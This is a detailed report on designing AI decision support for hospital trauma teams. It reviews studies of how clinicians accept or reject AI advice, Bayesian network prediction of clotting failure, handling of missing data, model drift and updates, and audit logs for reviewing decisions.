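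The recommendations may not have caused all of the improvement. Whether a recommendation was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether the decision was right (p = 0.47). Participants also did better in the recommendation vignettes before any recommendation appeared. Of the answers they settled on while the voice was still reading, 64% were correct, compared with 55% in the information-only vignettes, although the two displays were identical up to that point. For answers settled after the voice stopped, when the recommendation was on the screen, the gap was smaller, at 68% compared with 65%. Some of the early gap arises because anyone who corrected a wrong answer after seeing the advice moved into the later group, but this accounts for one or two percentage points at most, and chance could explain much of the rest.

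A participant who copied every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the clinicians. The researchers set the accuracy of the recommendations at 75%, so that figure doesn't indicate how good a real tool would be. The gap still raises the question of why the clinicians benefited so little from the advice.

### Advice that came after the decision

One reason is that participants had often finished before the recommendation appeared. In about half of all decisions, they gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first hospital vital signs, before the examination findings. They changed an answer in only 89 of the 816 decisions (11%). Of the recommendations the researchers had prepared, 103 of the 306 correct ones and 31 of the 102 wrong ones never appeared because the participant had already answered and moved on to the next vignette.

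The next table covers the decisions where the participant was still there to see the advice.

| What the participant did | Correct advice appeared (203) | Wrong advice appeared (71) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the right answer and kept it | 88 | 29 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| First answered after the advice, correctly | 29 | 6 |
| Had the wrong answer and kept it | 51 | 26 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15 | 2 |
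| First answered after the advice, incorrectly | Not listed | 6 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |

In the first column, the paper reports 69 wrong answers after correct advice, but the two groups it lists, 51 and 15, add up to 66. The total is probably right, because 132 correct answers, 69 wrong ones and two that ran out of time make 203. The missing three may be people who first answered after the advice and got it wrong, a group that the paper lists only for wrong advice. Alternatively, the groups may be mislabelled, and 15 people first answered incorrectly after the advice while three changed from right to wrong, which would also make 69. This is more plausible than the printed figures, in which as many people moved away from the right answer after correct advice as moved towards it.

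Correct advice changed 15 of 66 initially wrong answers, if the printed figures for that group are right. Wrong advice changed two of 31 initially right answers. The clinicians rarely changed an answer once they had committed to it, which protected them from bad advice but also meant that most of the good advice had no effect. Some of them may never have read the advice.

When asked afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because it "forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found the software's disagreement "discomfiting". A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency, because the resident assumed its training reflected the best standard. That resident might therefore have followed more of the advice, good and bad,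 in a real trauma room than at a computer.

The experiment tested participants individually, all of them from major trauma centres, and did not simulate a team in which someone else can see the screen and object.

### Anchoring under time pressure

Anchoring means sticking too closely to the first number or idea one meets, even after better evidence arrives. A team leader who hears "motorcycle, probable pelvic fracture" may anchor on the first plan she forms. If the software displays "low risk" before she examines the patient, she may anchor on that instead.

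Time pressure seems to strengthen both effects, keeping people closer to whichever came first, the advice or their own decision. Mastrianni and colleagues summarise an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who gave people a risk prediction at the start of a task. Those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from a wrong prediction. Cao and colleagues gave the advice after people had made a first decision, and those with more time were more likely to abandon that decision and accept the advice.

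The participants weren't experts, and their tasks included predicting students' performance and estimating counts. The wider evidence is also mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. Both results are plausible, because a hurried leader may accept advice to avoid having to think or ignore it because reading takes time. A designer can't assume either without watching leaders use the tool under time pressure.

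### Over-reliance and under-reliance among clinicians

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, is following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Studies of other specialties have found many cases of both.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This suggests that experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong advice. The figures don't predict how many errors a real tool would cause, because few hospitals would buy one that was wrong so often.

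Telling clinicians that advice comes from software may not make them more sceptical. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Clinicians may also still accept advice they trust less. The mostly nurse participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) trusted the incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, so the problem varies a good deal by task and profession.

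Clinicians may also fail to learn from their patients' outcomes that a tool is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians treated simulated patients whom an AI had wrongly sorted by sensitivity to a treatment. The physicians gave the treatment more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and rated it as more effective in them, though both groups recovered at the same rate. They did this even when the treatment had no effect on anyone. A trauma leader who orders a transfusion gets much weaker feedback than these physicians did, because she rarely finds out what would have happened without it.

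In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test, placing 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluids and a blood pressure drug for six patients with sepsis, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI and could revise the prescription. The researchers also asked whether the physician would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them. Two of the six recommendations each physician saw were unsafe.

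Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76), or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). Rejecting a safe dose wasn't necessarily a mistake, since doctors don't agree on the right dose in sepsis, but a tool also fails if it helps nobody because people reject its sound advice.

These results are reassuring only up to a point. The unsafe doses were extreme, whereas a bleeding model's typical error might look ordinary, such as an estimate of 8% for a patient whose true risk is 30%. The physicians also had no time pressure, with about seven minutes per patient. Junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. In one scenario per physician, the "nurse" argued against the physician's decision, and two juniors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation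 then let it through. A confident colleague who trusts the AI's recommendation could have the same effect in a crowded trauma room.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. This is another reason not to require a written justification only from leaders who reject the advice.

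### Do reasons help?

Clinicians who can see an AI tool's reasons sometimes, but not always, catch its mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, enough to be wrong but believable.

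When the radiologists saw the wrong advice before reading the image, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with heatmaps. The least experienced readers improved most.

The study is small, though, and everyone used the heatmaps last. By then they had seen these mammograms twice and practised with the AI, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity. They still got about one in six altered cases wrong.

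Festor and colleagues had less encouraging results when they tracked the eye movements of 19 of their physicians. The screen offered four kinds of explanation for the AI's advice. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. They presumably needed no explanation to reject the advice because the dose looked absurd.

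Other results on explanations are also mixed. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), accuracy was highest when the AI advice came with a mark on the image. All the advice was correct, however, so the study can't show whether marks help people reject bad advice. *MDEF-AI* (2026) cites systematic reviews in which explanations didn't consistently improve decisions. Mastrianni and colleagues list studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. They also cite evidence that an explanation can raise clinicians' confidence even when they think it is a poor one. A tool that writes its reasons in fluent prose might make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats this as plausible but notes that the studies it found hadn't tested it directly.

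A heatmap may have worked for Pesapane's radiologists because it pointed to a part of the image they could inspect themselves. In the trauma room, "fluid in abdomen" is a similarly useful reason because the leader can check the scan, whereas a list of 13 weighted variables doesn't give the leader a specific finding to check.

Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether AI advice and explanations are helping. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether explanations work by asking team leaders if they felt surer.

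### Should the leader decide first?

Many researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a provisional judgement before they see the advice. Pesapane's team suggests that radiologists first read the images unaided and record their impression. This is attractive for accountability because the leader has done her own thinking, and the hospital can later tell what she thought before the software influenced her. Patients may also like this approach. In the first of the two experiments in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), participants said without prompting that they preferred the physician to form an assessment first.

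Evidence that making clinicians decide before they see the advice improves decisions is limited. Pesapane's radiologists also read some altered cases before seeing the AI's rating, and in 33.9% of these they changed a correct reading to match the wrong advice. That is only slightly lower than the 36.1% when the advice came first, and arguably worse, because the radiologists might have made some of the mistakes in the 36.1% without the advice. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, making people decide first can reduce their acceptance of both right and wrong advice. In their own study, where most participants had decided before the recommendation appeared, participants left 51 wrong answers unchanged after seeing correct advice.

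Deciding first also takes time. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI in diagnosis, found that clinicians who used AI as a second opinion made better decisions about what to do next than clinicians with conventional resources alone. They averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds after the researchers removed six participants who had not followed the instructions, all from the second-opinion group. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people choosing medications under time pressure were faster, and about as accurate, when the advice came before their decision. They weren't clinicians, but this experiment bears most directly on speed.

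An extra minute matters little in an 11-minute written case. But suppose the motorcyclist's spleen is bleeding, and the tool detects it at minute 1 from the trend in his pulse. The leader is helping with a difficult airway and doesn't record a plan until minute 4. Under a strict decide-first rule, the software would withhold a correct warning for three minutes. If he died, the leader would have to answer for a delay caused by the hospital's own rule.

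The hospital can roughly estimate the effect of holding back every alert until the leader has decided. Suppose the tool raises 100 alerts in a year, of which 40 are correct, and in 15 of those the leader hasn't yet recognised the bleeding. Holding back the alerts would delay the warning for those 15 patients. If deciding first also stopped leaders from following six of the 60 false alerts, the hospital would avoid six unnecessary transfusions but delay 15 necessary ones. When minutes affect survival, the harm from those delays outweighs the benefit, and nobody has shown that deciding first would prevent as many as six unnecessary transfusions.

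The rule makes much more sense before the patient arrives. Leaders in the ShockMatrix pilot had time then to enter their own predictions, and the tool could have shown its estimate as soon as they finished. After arrival, the leader can tell the team her plan aloud if she has a moment, but the advice should appear at its set time whether or not she has spoken.

The drawback of early advice is that it rests on fewer findings. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that a later recommendation may be more accurate but less likely to change what the team does. For the motorcyclist, a warning at minute 1, marked as lacking the ultrasound result, would let the leader order blood to the room and wait for the scan before transfusing it.

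### Design rules

"Tested" below means that researchers compared the choice with an alternative. None of these comparisons took place during the care of real trauma patients, so a hospital should try even the tested rules in its own simulations before using them.

| Rule | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| If the tool recommends a treatment, display the main findings beside the recommendation | Tested with trauma clinicians, online | The combination beat no support; whether it beats findings alone is unknown |
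| List important findings that are still missing | Judgement | Mastrianni and colleagues suggest it because their own displays omitted them |
| Beside any risk estimate, name the outcome it predicts and show the alert threshold | Judgement | Physicians found "medium risk" hard to act on |
| Display advice before leaders usually commit to a plan | Judgement | Participants had moved on before about a third of recommendations appeared, but nobody tested earlier advice in trauma |
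| Before the patient arrives, ask the leader for her own view first | Judgement | The ShockMatrix pilot showed that leaders can do this, not that it improves their decisions |
| Once the patient is in the room, never hold back an urgent warning until the leader has answered | Tested on speed, with people who weren't clinicians | Advice first was faster and about as accurate; the effect on survival is unknown |
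| Give one or two reasons that the leader can check on the patient or the scan | Judgement | Heatmaps seemed to help six radiologists, but evidence on explanations is mixed |
| Make rejecting advice as easy as accepting it | Tested outside medicine | People corrected fewer errors when correction took extra effort |
| Let the leader get a second opinion quickly when she and the tool disagree | Judgement | Intensive care physicians asked for help more often after unsafe advice |

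## Adapting to new data, missing data, different users and model updates

If the estimated risk of major bleeding was 10% when a leader first looked at the tool's screen and is 31% later in the same case, she needs to know why it changed before she acts on it, and anyone who reviews the case needs to know which figure she saw. Developers may call a tool "adaptive" because its estimate changes like this, but they also use the word for other changes that affect the leader differently.

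| What changes | Example | Effect on the leader's ability to explain her decision |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate, as findings arrive | The risk rises when a nurse enters a low blood pressure | She can explain the change if the screen shows which finding caused it |
| The inputs, when some are missing | The tool runs without an ultrasound result | She may believe a finding was normal when nobody had checked |
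| The display, for the phase or the user | A junior doctor's screen has more explanation than a consultant's | She and a colleague may discuss the same patient from different information |
| The model, after installation | The developer retrains it on newer patients | What she learned about its weaknesses may no longer be true |

### Revising an estimate as findings arrive

Bayesian updating is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It requires a starting risk and a likelihood ratio for each finding. The ratio is how many times as common the finding is in patients with the condition as in patients without it. If 40% of patients with major bleeding have a finding and 10% of other patients have it, the ratio is 4. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated risk, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

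The calculation uses odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital after firefighters cut her out of a crashed car. At this hospital, 10% of similar patients have major bleeding. Her systolic blood pressure is 84 mmHg, and an ultrasound then shows no fluid in her abdomen. The figures in this example are invented.

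| Minute | New finding | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | | 0.111 | 10% |
| 2 | Systolic pressure 84 | 4 | 0.111 × 4 = 0.444 | 31% |
| 4 | No fluid on ultrasound | 0.3 | 0.444 × 0.3 = 0.133 | 12% |

With an alert threshold of 20%, the alert would appear at minute 2 and disappear at minute 4. If the leader ordered blood at minute 3 and the hospital kept only the last figure, a reviewer would think she had transfused a patient with a 12% risk.

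The display can show each change and the reason for it in a few words, such as "31%, up from 10%: systolic pressure 84" and then "12%, down from 31%: no fluid on ultrasound". The leader can then question one step without rejecting the whole estimate. If the doctor doing the ultrasound says he had a poor view, she can ignore the scan and go back to 31%.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient is bleeding, one finding gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C), where A and B are the findings and C is whether the patient is bleeding. Trauma findings often aren't independent in this way. The Shock Index, for example, includes the systolic pressure. If the software treated a low pressure and a high Shock Index as separate findings with a ratio of 4 each,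 the woman's risk would rise from 10% to 64%, although the second finding adds little to the first.

### How a Bayesian network predicts clotting failure

A Bayesian network reduces this double counting by representing how the findings are related. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that describe how strongly each variable depends on the variables pointing to it.

The best-documented example in trauma is a network that predicts trauma-induced coagulopathy, a failure of clotting after injury. Teams need to recognise it early because they may have to give plasma and other clotting products as well as red cells, and these treatments can harm patients whose blood clots normally. In *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*, Perkins, Yet and colleagues took the network's structure from published research. It includes five causes of clotting failure: poor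 blood supply to the tissues, tissue damage, acid in the blood, low body temperature and dilution of the blood by fluids. The trauma team can't observe all of these directly, so the software infers them from 14 findings available during the primary survey, such as pulse, blood pressure, lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and whether the pelvis is unstable.

When a nurse enters a high lactate, the software raises the probability that the tissues have a poor blood supply, which raises the probability of coagulopathy. A low blood pressure then adds less to that probability than it would have alone, because it is also evidence of a poor blood supply.

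Perkins and colleagues estimated the strength of these relationships from 600 patients treated at the Royal London Hospital between 2007 and 2011, then tested the network on 491 others.

| Patients | Number | With coagulopathy | Area under the curve (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal London, used for development | 600 | 71 | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.95) |
| Royal London, later patients | 373 | 39 | 0.96 (0.94 to 0.99) |
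| Oxford and Cologne | 118 | 15 | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.0) |

These are strong results, although only 15 patients in the other two hospitals had the condition. The outcome is also a better target than "received a transfusion" because the network does not simply reproduce past teams' decisions about blood. Perkins and colleagues classified patients using laboratory tests and other clinical data, and experts settled the 113 unclear cases. The condition also matters to patients, since 54% of those who had it died, compared with 5.5% of the rest.

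The investigators also report that the network underestimates the risk in patients with catastrophic head injuries. Over 80% of the cases it missed were patients with these injuries and no major injuries elsewhere. It sometimes overestimates the risk in people who had been exerting themselves hard and had minor injuries from an assault, because extreme exercise also makes the blood acidic. The study excluded patients who took blood-thinning medication, and the network isn't designed to predict their clotting problems.

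Expert air ambulance clinicians may be about as good as the network at ranking patients by their risk of clotting failure. In *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction*, Marsden, Perkins and colleagues (2025) compared a prehospital version of the network with 51 expert clinicians at two air ambulance sites in southern England. Across 184 assessments of 135 patients, the area under the curve was 0.87 for the network and 0.83 for the clinicians, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). The network's probabilities were better calibrated, so it may help experts mainly by correcting their estimates of that risk.

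### Explaining what moved the estimate

In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) recalculate the estimate with one finding removed, because the software can't simply list a ratio for each of 14 related findings. In their example, the average risk is 9.7% and six findings together raise it to 20%. Removing the fourth finding would reduce the estimate to 11%, so that finding raised the risk, while removing the third would increase it to 27%, so that one lowered it. The software ranks the findings by how much difference each makes, keeps at least half of them, and sorts them into those that support the change in risk and those that count against it.

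For one real patient, the network estimated an 11% risk of coagulopathy. Over 500 ml of fluid before arrival, a low level of consciousness, blood in the chest and a high-energy injury raised the estimate. A systolic pressure of 168, a normal lactate and no broken long bones lowered it. A second level of explanation, covering the hidden causes, indicated that the patient probably had a good blood supply to the tissues but might well have severe injuries. If the pressure later falls, a leader who has seen these explanations knows that one of the main reasons for reassurance has gone.

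However, the wording needs work. The same output shows a "14% INCREASE in risk" for the patient compared with the average trauma patient. This is a relative increase, equal to little more than one percentage point, but a hurried reader could easily add 14 to 11 and get 25%.

Removing findings one at a time can also hide important evidence. Lactate, blood acidity and base deficit (another measure of acid) overlap so much that removing any one of them may barely change the estimate, even if together they are the main reason for it. The display should treat such findings as a group.

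Kyrimi and colleagues showed ten cases to 16 clinicians and asked which facts mattered most. In 71% of the 160 responses, the software's explanation included at least half of the facts the clinician had named. But the researchers used only cases the network had got right, so the study didn't test whether the explanations would help a clinician notice a wrong estimate.

### Missing data

A Bayesian network can produce an estimate when some inputs are missing. Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues, who developed the coagulopathy network, explain in *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression* (2024) that it uses prior probabilities in place of the missing values. They were replying to Brac and colleagues, who had built a simpler five-item score and argued that the network's 14 inputs, three of them from laboratory tests, were too many for the first minutes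 of care.

The developers' best evidence is a small test during real care, in which the area under the curve was 0.77 within seconds of arrival, 0.84 within three minutes and 0.87 after six to 15 minutes, when blood gas results were available. The team can get a rough estimate immediately and a better one later. The developers' comparison of the network's 0.93 with the simpler score's 0.83 is less convincing because the figures come from different patients, and the simpler score also reached 0.93 in its own prospective test of 230 patients.

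An estimate based on almost no information looks the same as one based on a full examination. If nobody has entered any findings, the network can only return something close to the average risk, which was about 11% in the patients Perkins and colleagues studied. A leader who sees "11%" may think the tool has found little wrong with the patient.

Software can also treat a missing result as normal. Perkins and colleagues recorded an ultrasound as negative if it showed no fluid or if the team saw no clinical need to do it. That may be reasonable in a research study, since a team that decides against a scan usually has a reason. But during a resuscitation, the scan may be missing because the machine is broken. If a nurse enters "negative" for the woman from the crashed car before anyone has scanned her, her calculated risk drops from 31% to 12%.

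The form should therefore have separate options for "clear", "fluid seen", "not done" and "not needed", and default to "not done". The screen should also show how many inputs the estimate used and how much the most important missing one could change it. Suppose ultrasound detects fluid in 73% of patients with major bleeding and wrongly suggests it in 10% of the others. At minute 2, the screen could show "31%. Ultrasound pending: 12% if clear, 76% if it shows fluid." The leader can then decide whether to wait for the scan, and can explain the decision afterwards.

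Many values are missing because entering them takes work. In a pilot by Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues, five people thought aloud while using a decision-support tool built around a coagulopathy model. The researchers recorded 40 usability problems with entering data and 11 with the output. The tool scored 60 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, below the usual benchmark of 68. Three of the five thought it would be useful in their practice.

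The score is very uncertain because it comes from five participants, and the pilot's first purpose was to test the study method, which had 18 problems of its own. Still, the results suggest that the developers should fix data entry first, because a clinician who struggles with the form will leave gaps, and the network will fill them in without warning.

### Should juniors and experts see different displays?

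A display can reasonably change with the phase of care and the user. Before arrival, the team leader needs the expected injuries and a list of what the ambulance crew hasn't reported. During the primary survey, she needs the current estimate and the last finding that changed it. The blood bank needs to know only whether to prepare blood, how much and who asked for it.

Changing the display according to seniority is harder to justify. Juniors may need more explanation because wrong advice tends to mislead them more often, as it did in the mammogram experiment. An expert may find the same explanation distracting. But both might be looking at the same wall screen, and the active leader can change within minutes, so the software would have to guess who was in charge.

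Small differences in presentation can also change what people conclude. In *Presenting predictions and performance of probabilistic models for clinical decision support*, Alptekin, Wohlgemut and colleagues (2025) showed 25 trauma clinicians the coagulopathy network's predictions for three patients as bar charts, gauges or icon arrays (rows of small figures, some coloured in). The clinicians judged the borderline patient's risk differently depending on the type of chart. They also had different but consistent preferences, so the researchers recommend letting users choose.

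That recommendation may make the tool more pleasant to use, but clinicians most need a shared view when a patient is borderline. If the fellow has chosen a gauge and the attending a bar chart, they could disagree about giving blood because their displays differ. Alptekin and colleagues did not compare juniors with experts. A planned London trial will show hospital teams coagulopathy and other risks before the patient arrives, according to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah (2026). It will enrol only senior decision-makers, so it won't make that comparison either.

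The hospital should give everyone in the room the same estimate, findings, chart and alert threshold until someone tests varying them by user. Anyone who wants more explanation can open it. Juniors can get extra help in training, where they have time to read it and a senior colleague can ask what they would have done without the tool.

### Models that copy what teams usually do

*Exploring Runtime Decision Support for Trauma Resuscitation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts the trauma team's next steps instead of the patient's condition. Every minute, the model predicted which of 61 activities, such as checking a pulse or giving oxygen, the team would perform in the next minute. Medical experts had coded the activities from videos of 201 resuscitations.

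The best version had an average F1 score of 0.67. An F1 score combines the share of predicted activities that happened with the share of actual activities that the model predicted, and 1 is perfect. The average gives more weight to common activities, which obscures poor results on many others. Only 16 of the 61 activities scored above 0.5. For some long activities, such as giving oxygen, the model predicted that the team would continue but failed to predict when they would start, which is when a reminder would have been useful.

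The model relied mostly on the team's routine. It scored 0.65 using only the activities already performed and 0.45 using only information about the patient. Li and colleagues warn that a high-performing system trained on such records "would keep recommending erroneous steps", because deviations from protocol are common in trauma care. If teams usually forget to recheck breathing after inserting a tube, a perfect predictor would never prompt them to do it, and doing so would lower its accuracy score.

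A leader would also struggle to justify following this kind of advice, since "most teams do this next" is not a medical reason. The researchers suggest instead comparing predictions based on routine with predictions based on the patient, to find moments when a team may have followed routine while the patient needed something else. Experts could then review those moments on film.

They also proposed focusing on a few critical activities, as Mastrianni and colleagues later did in their experiment with advice on blood transfusion and brain surgery. TraumaFlow, which Bruckelt and colleagues tested, takes its next steps from a guideline, so it doesn't copy past teams.

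### When a model goes out of date

A model can also become less accurate after installation without anyone changing it. This is called drift, and it can happen when the patients change or when the hospital starts measuring or treating them differently.

In the coagulopathy study, for example, Royal London patients who arrived after October 2011 had less severe injuries than those in the development group (a median Injury Severity Score of 13, down from 16) and were less likely to die (7.5%, down from 11.8%). The network still ranked the later patients very well by risk, which is all that the area under the curve measures. But its calibration figures suggest that among later patients with an estimate of 50%, about 65% had coagulopathy (confidence interval roughly 54% to 74%).

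Moving a model to another hospital can cause a much larger error. *Prediction of trauma-induced coagulopathy in early polytrauma* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 183 patients with multiple injuries at a hospital in Ningxia, China, of whom 123 (67%) had coagulopathy, or clotting failure. Perkins and colleagues found it in 11% of theirs. The two studies selected different patients, so the difference doesn't mean that coagulopathy is six times as common in Ningxia, but it does show why the starting risk has to fit the patients. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a risk from 11% to 33%, or from 67% to 89%.

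Hospitals will find drift hard to detect from missed patients alone. The invented hospital described earlier has 80 bleeding patients a year and a tool that catches 85% of them. In three months it would see about 20 bleeding patients and expect the tool to miss three. If sensitivity dropped to 70%, it would expect six misses. But an unchanged tool would also miss six or more by chance in about one out of every 15 quarters, so the hospital would need many months of data, or data from several hospitals, to be confident that sensitivity had dropped.

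It can spot changes in the inputs much sooner. If the share of patients with no haemoglobin reading jumps overnight from its usual 10% to 60%, a data link has probably failed. The clinical information lead should check for missing inputs every day. They should also review alert rates monthly and calibration at least once a year, separately for groups such as older patients.

The tool's success can distort these checks. If an alert leads the team to treat a patient early and her blood then clots normally, the alert looks false. A model retrained on such patients may underestimate the risk for similar patients, as happened with the asthma patients in van Geloven and colleagues' example. Developers therefore need to know who received early treatment and whether the tool prompted it.

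### Updating the model

Retraining can correct drift, but it can also surprise the people who use the tool. Suppose the old version made ten errors in every 100 cases, nearly all in patients over 80, and leaders had learned to double-check its estimates for them. The new version makes six errors, mostly in young adults. Although it is more accurate, leaders may keep overruling its correct estimates for older patients and trust its wrong ones for young adults. They need to practise with the new version before they can fairly be held accountable for decisions made with it.

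A trauma tool shouldn't retrain itself after each case, because nobody could test it or train staff on it before it changed again. The developer should release numbered versions and keep each one, with its settings and alert threshold, so that an investigator can re-enter a patient's findings and get the figure the trauma team leader saw. The audit log should record which version was running.

In the United States, developers of AI tools that count as medical devices can get some updates approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. The last column of the table gives invented examples for a bleeding tool.

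| Part of the plan | What it describes | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Which changes the developer expects to make | Re-estimate the model's probabilities once a year, using the same inputs |
| Methodology | How the developer will build, test and introduce them | Test on the latest year's patients; release only if sensitivity is at least 85% overall and in patients over 65 |
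| Impact assessment | The effects of the changes | Number of extra alerts; harm if the new version misses different patients |

The FDA reviews the plan when the developer applies to market the device. The developer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary for the law firm Ballard Spahr (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. Extending the bleeding tool to children would probably need one.

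This arrangement is sensible because hospitals would be left using outdated models if every correction had to go through a slow approval process. But a plan agreed between a developer and a regulator doesn't ensure that a leader on the night shift knows the tool has changed. An update can also meet its national targets and still perform worse at one hospital.

The hospital should decide when to switch to a new version of the model, and should be able to switch back. Before switching, it can run the new version in silent mode, with its output hidden from the treating team, and compare it with the old one on the same patients. The trauma director should closely review every patient for whom only one version raises an alert, and check that the alert threshold still makes sense. Team leaders should then see several of those cases in training, including some where the new version is wrong, and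 the screen should show a notice of the change for the first few weeks.

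## Recording decisions and disagreements for later review

If a patient dies after a leader rejects the tool's advice, someone will have to work out what the screen displayed, whether the leader saw it, what she did and why. The patient's notes are a poor source. According to *The performance and assessment of hospital trauma teams*, people who review only the notes miss 80% of the resuscitation errors that reviewers find on video.

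An audit log is a time-stamped record of what the tool received, what it showed, which version ran and what the clinician did. Software can record most of this automatically, but the clinician's reasons are harder to capture. Bignami and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk medical systems.

### What the log should contain

| What to record | What a reviewer can find out from it |
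|---|---|
| Every input, with its source and age | Whether the tool had a wrong, late or outdated reading |
| Missing values | Whether nobody did the test or nobody entered the result |
| Model version and alert threshold | Whether the same findings would produce the same advice today |
| The output, exactly as displayed | What the leader could have read |
| When the output appeared, and when the leader saw or heard it | Whether the advice came before her decision |
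| The action, and who ordered it | Whether the team followed the advice, and which leader decided |
| The reason | Whether following or rejecting the advice made sense at the time |

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard format called MedLog that covers much of this list. It has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's internal workings, the output, the outcome and feedback from users. The software opens a record when the model starts running and fills in the other fields later, so a record exists even if the model crashes before it produces an answer.

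A trauma hospital would need to add to this format. The timestamps in the MedLog header show when the model ran and when it fetched its data, which may be well before the team leader learned of the result. Software can't detect whether she has read a screen, but if she repeats each recommendation back to the person who told her about it, the scribe (whoever is keeping the record) can tap "leader told". If nobody taps it, the log should record the time as unknown. Noori and colleagues also note that decisions are harder to attribute to one clinician in hospital teams than in outpatient clinics. The trauma log should therefore name the active leader and any senior doctor present, and record when the leader changes.

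The age of each input matters because old data can make a patient look safer. Noori and colleagues logged the predictions of a model that warns of organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk estimate fell from 0.18 when the latest lactate result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. A doctor could easily have mistaken the drop for recovery. The developers' earlier tests had found only a minor effect, but those tests left out periods when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing. A patient transferred from a rural hospital may also arrive with a lactate result several hours old.

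Missing entries can also mislead a reviewer. *Documentation of Extended Focused Assessment with Sonography in Trauma (eFAST)* covered 335 trauma patients whose ultrasound scans researchers had witnessed, and found that staff often documented the scans incompletely. They were more likely to document a scan if the patient was very ill or the scan was abnormal. A missing entry may therefore mean that the scan was normal and nobody recorded it, or that nobody did a scan.

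### A log for one patient

In the earlier example, firefighters cut a woman out of a crashed car. Her estimated risk of major bleeding rose to 31%, then fell to 12% after an apparently clear ultrasound. Suppose the leader doesn't trust the scan. This invented log uses an alert threshold of 20%.

| Minutes from arrival | Event | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Tool starts | Version 3.2; fellow leading, attending present; no findings entered; risk 10% |
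| 2:05 | New input | Systolic pressure 84, from the monitor |
| 2:06 | Screen changes | 31%. "Activate massive haemorrhage protocol." Ultrasound not done |
| 2:30 | Leader told | She repeats the advice and says she will wait for the scan |
| 4:00 | New input | Ultrasound "clear", entered by a nurse |
| 4:01 | Screen changes | 12%. "Do not activate. Reassess." |
| 4:15 | Leader told | She repeats the advice |
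| 4:25 | **Override** | She activates the protocol. Reason tapped: "Finding unreliable". Scribe's note: "Poor view on scan, patient still grey" |
| 9:40 | New input | Second ultrasound shows fluid in the abdomen; risk 76% |
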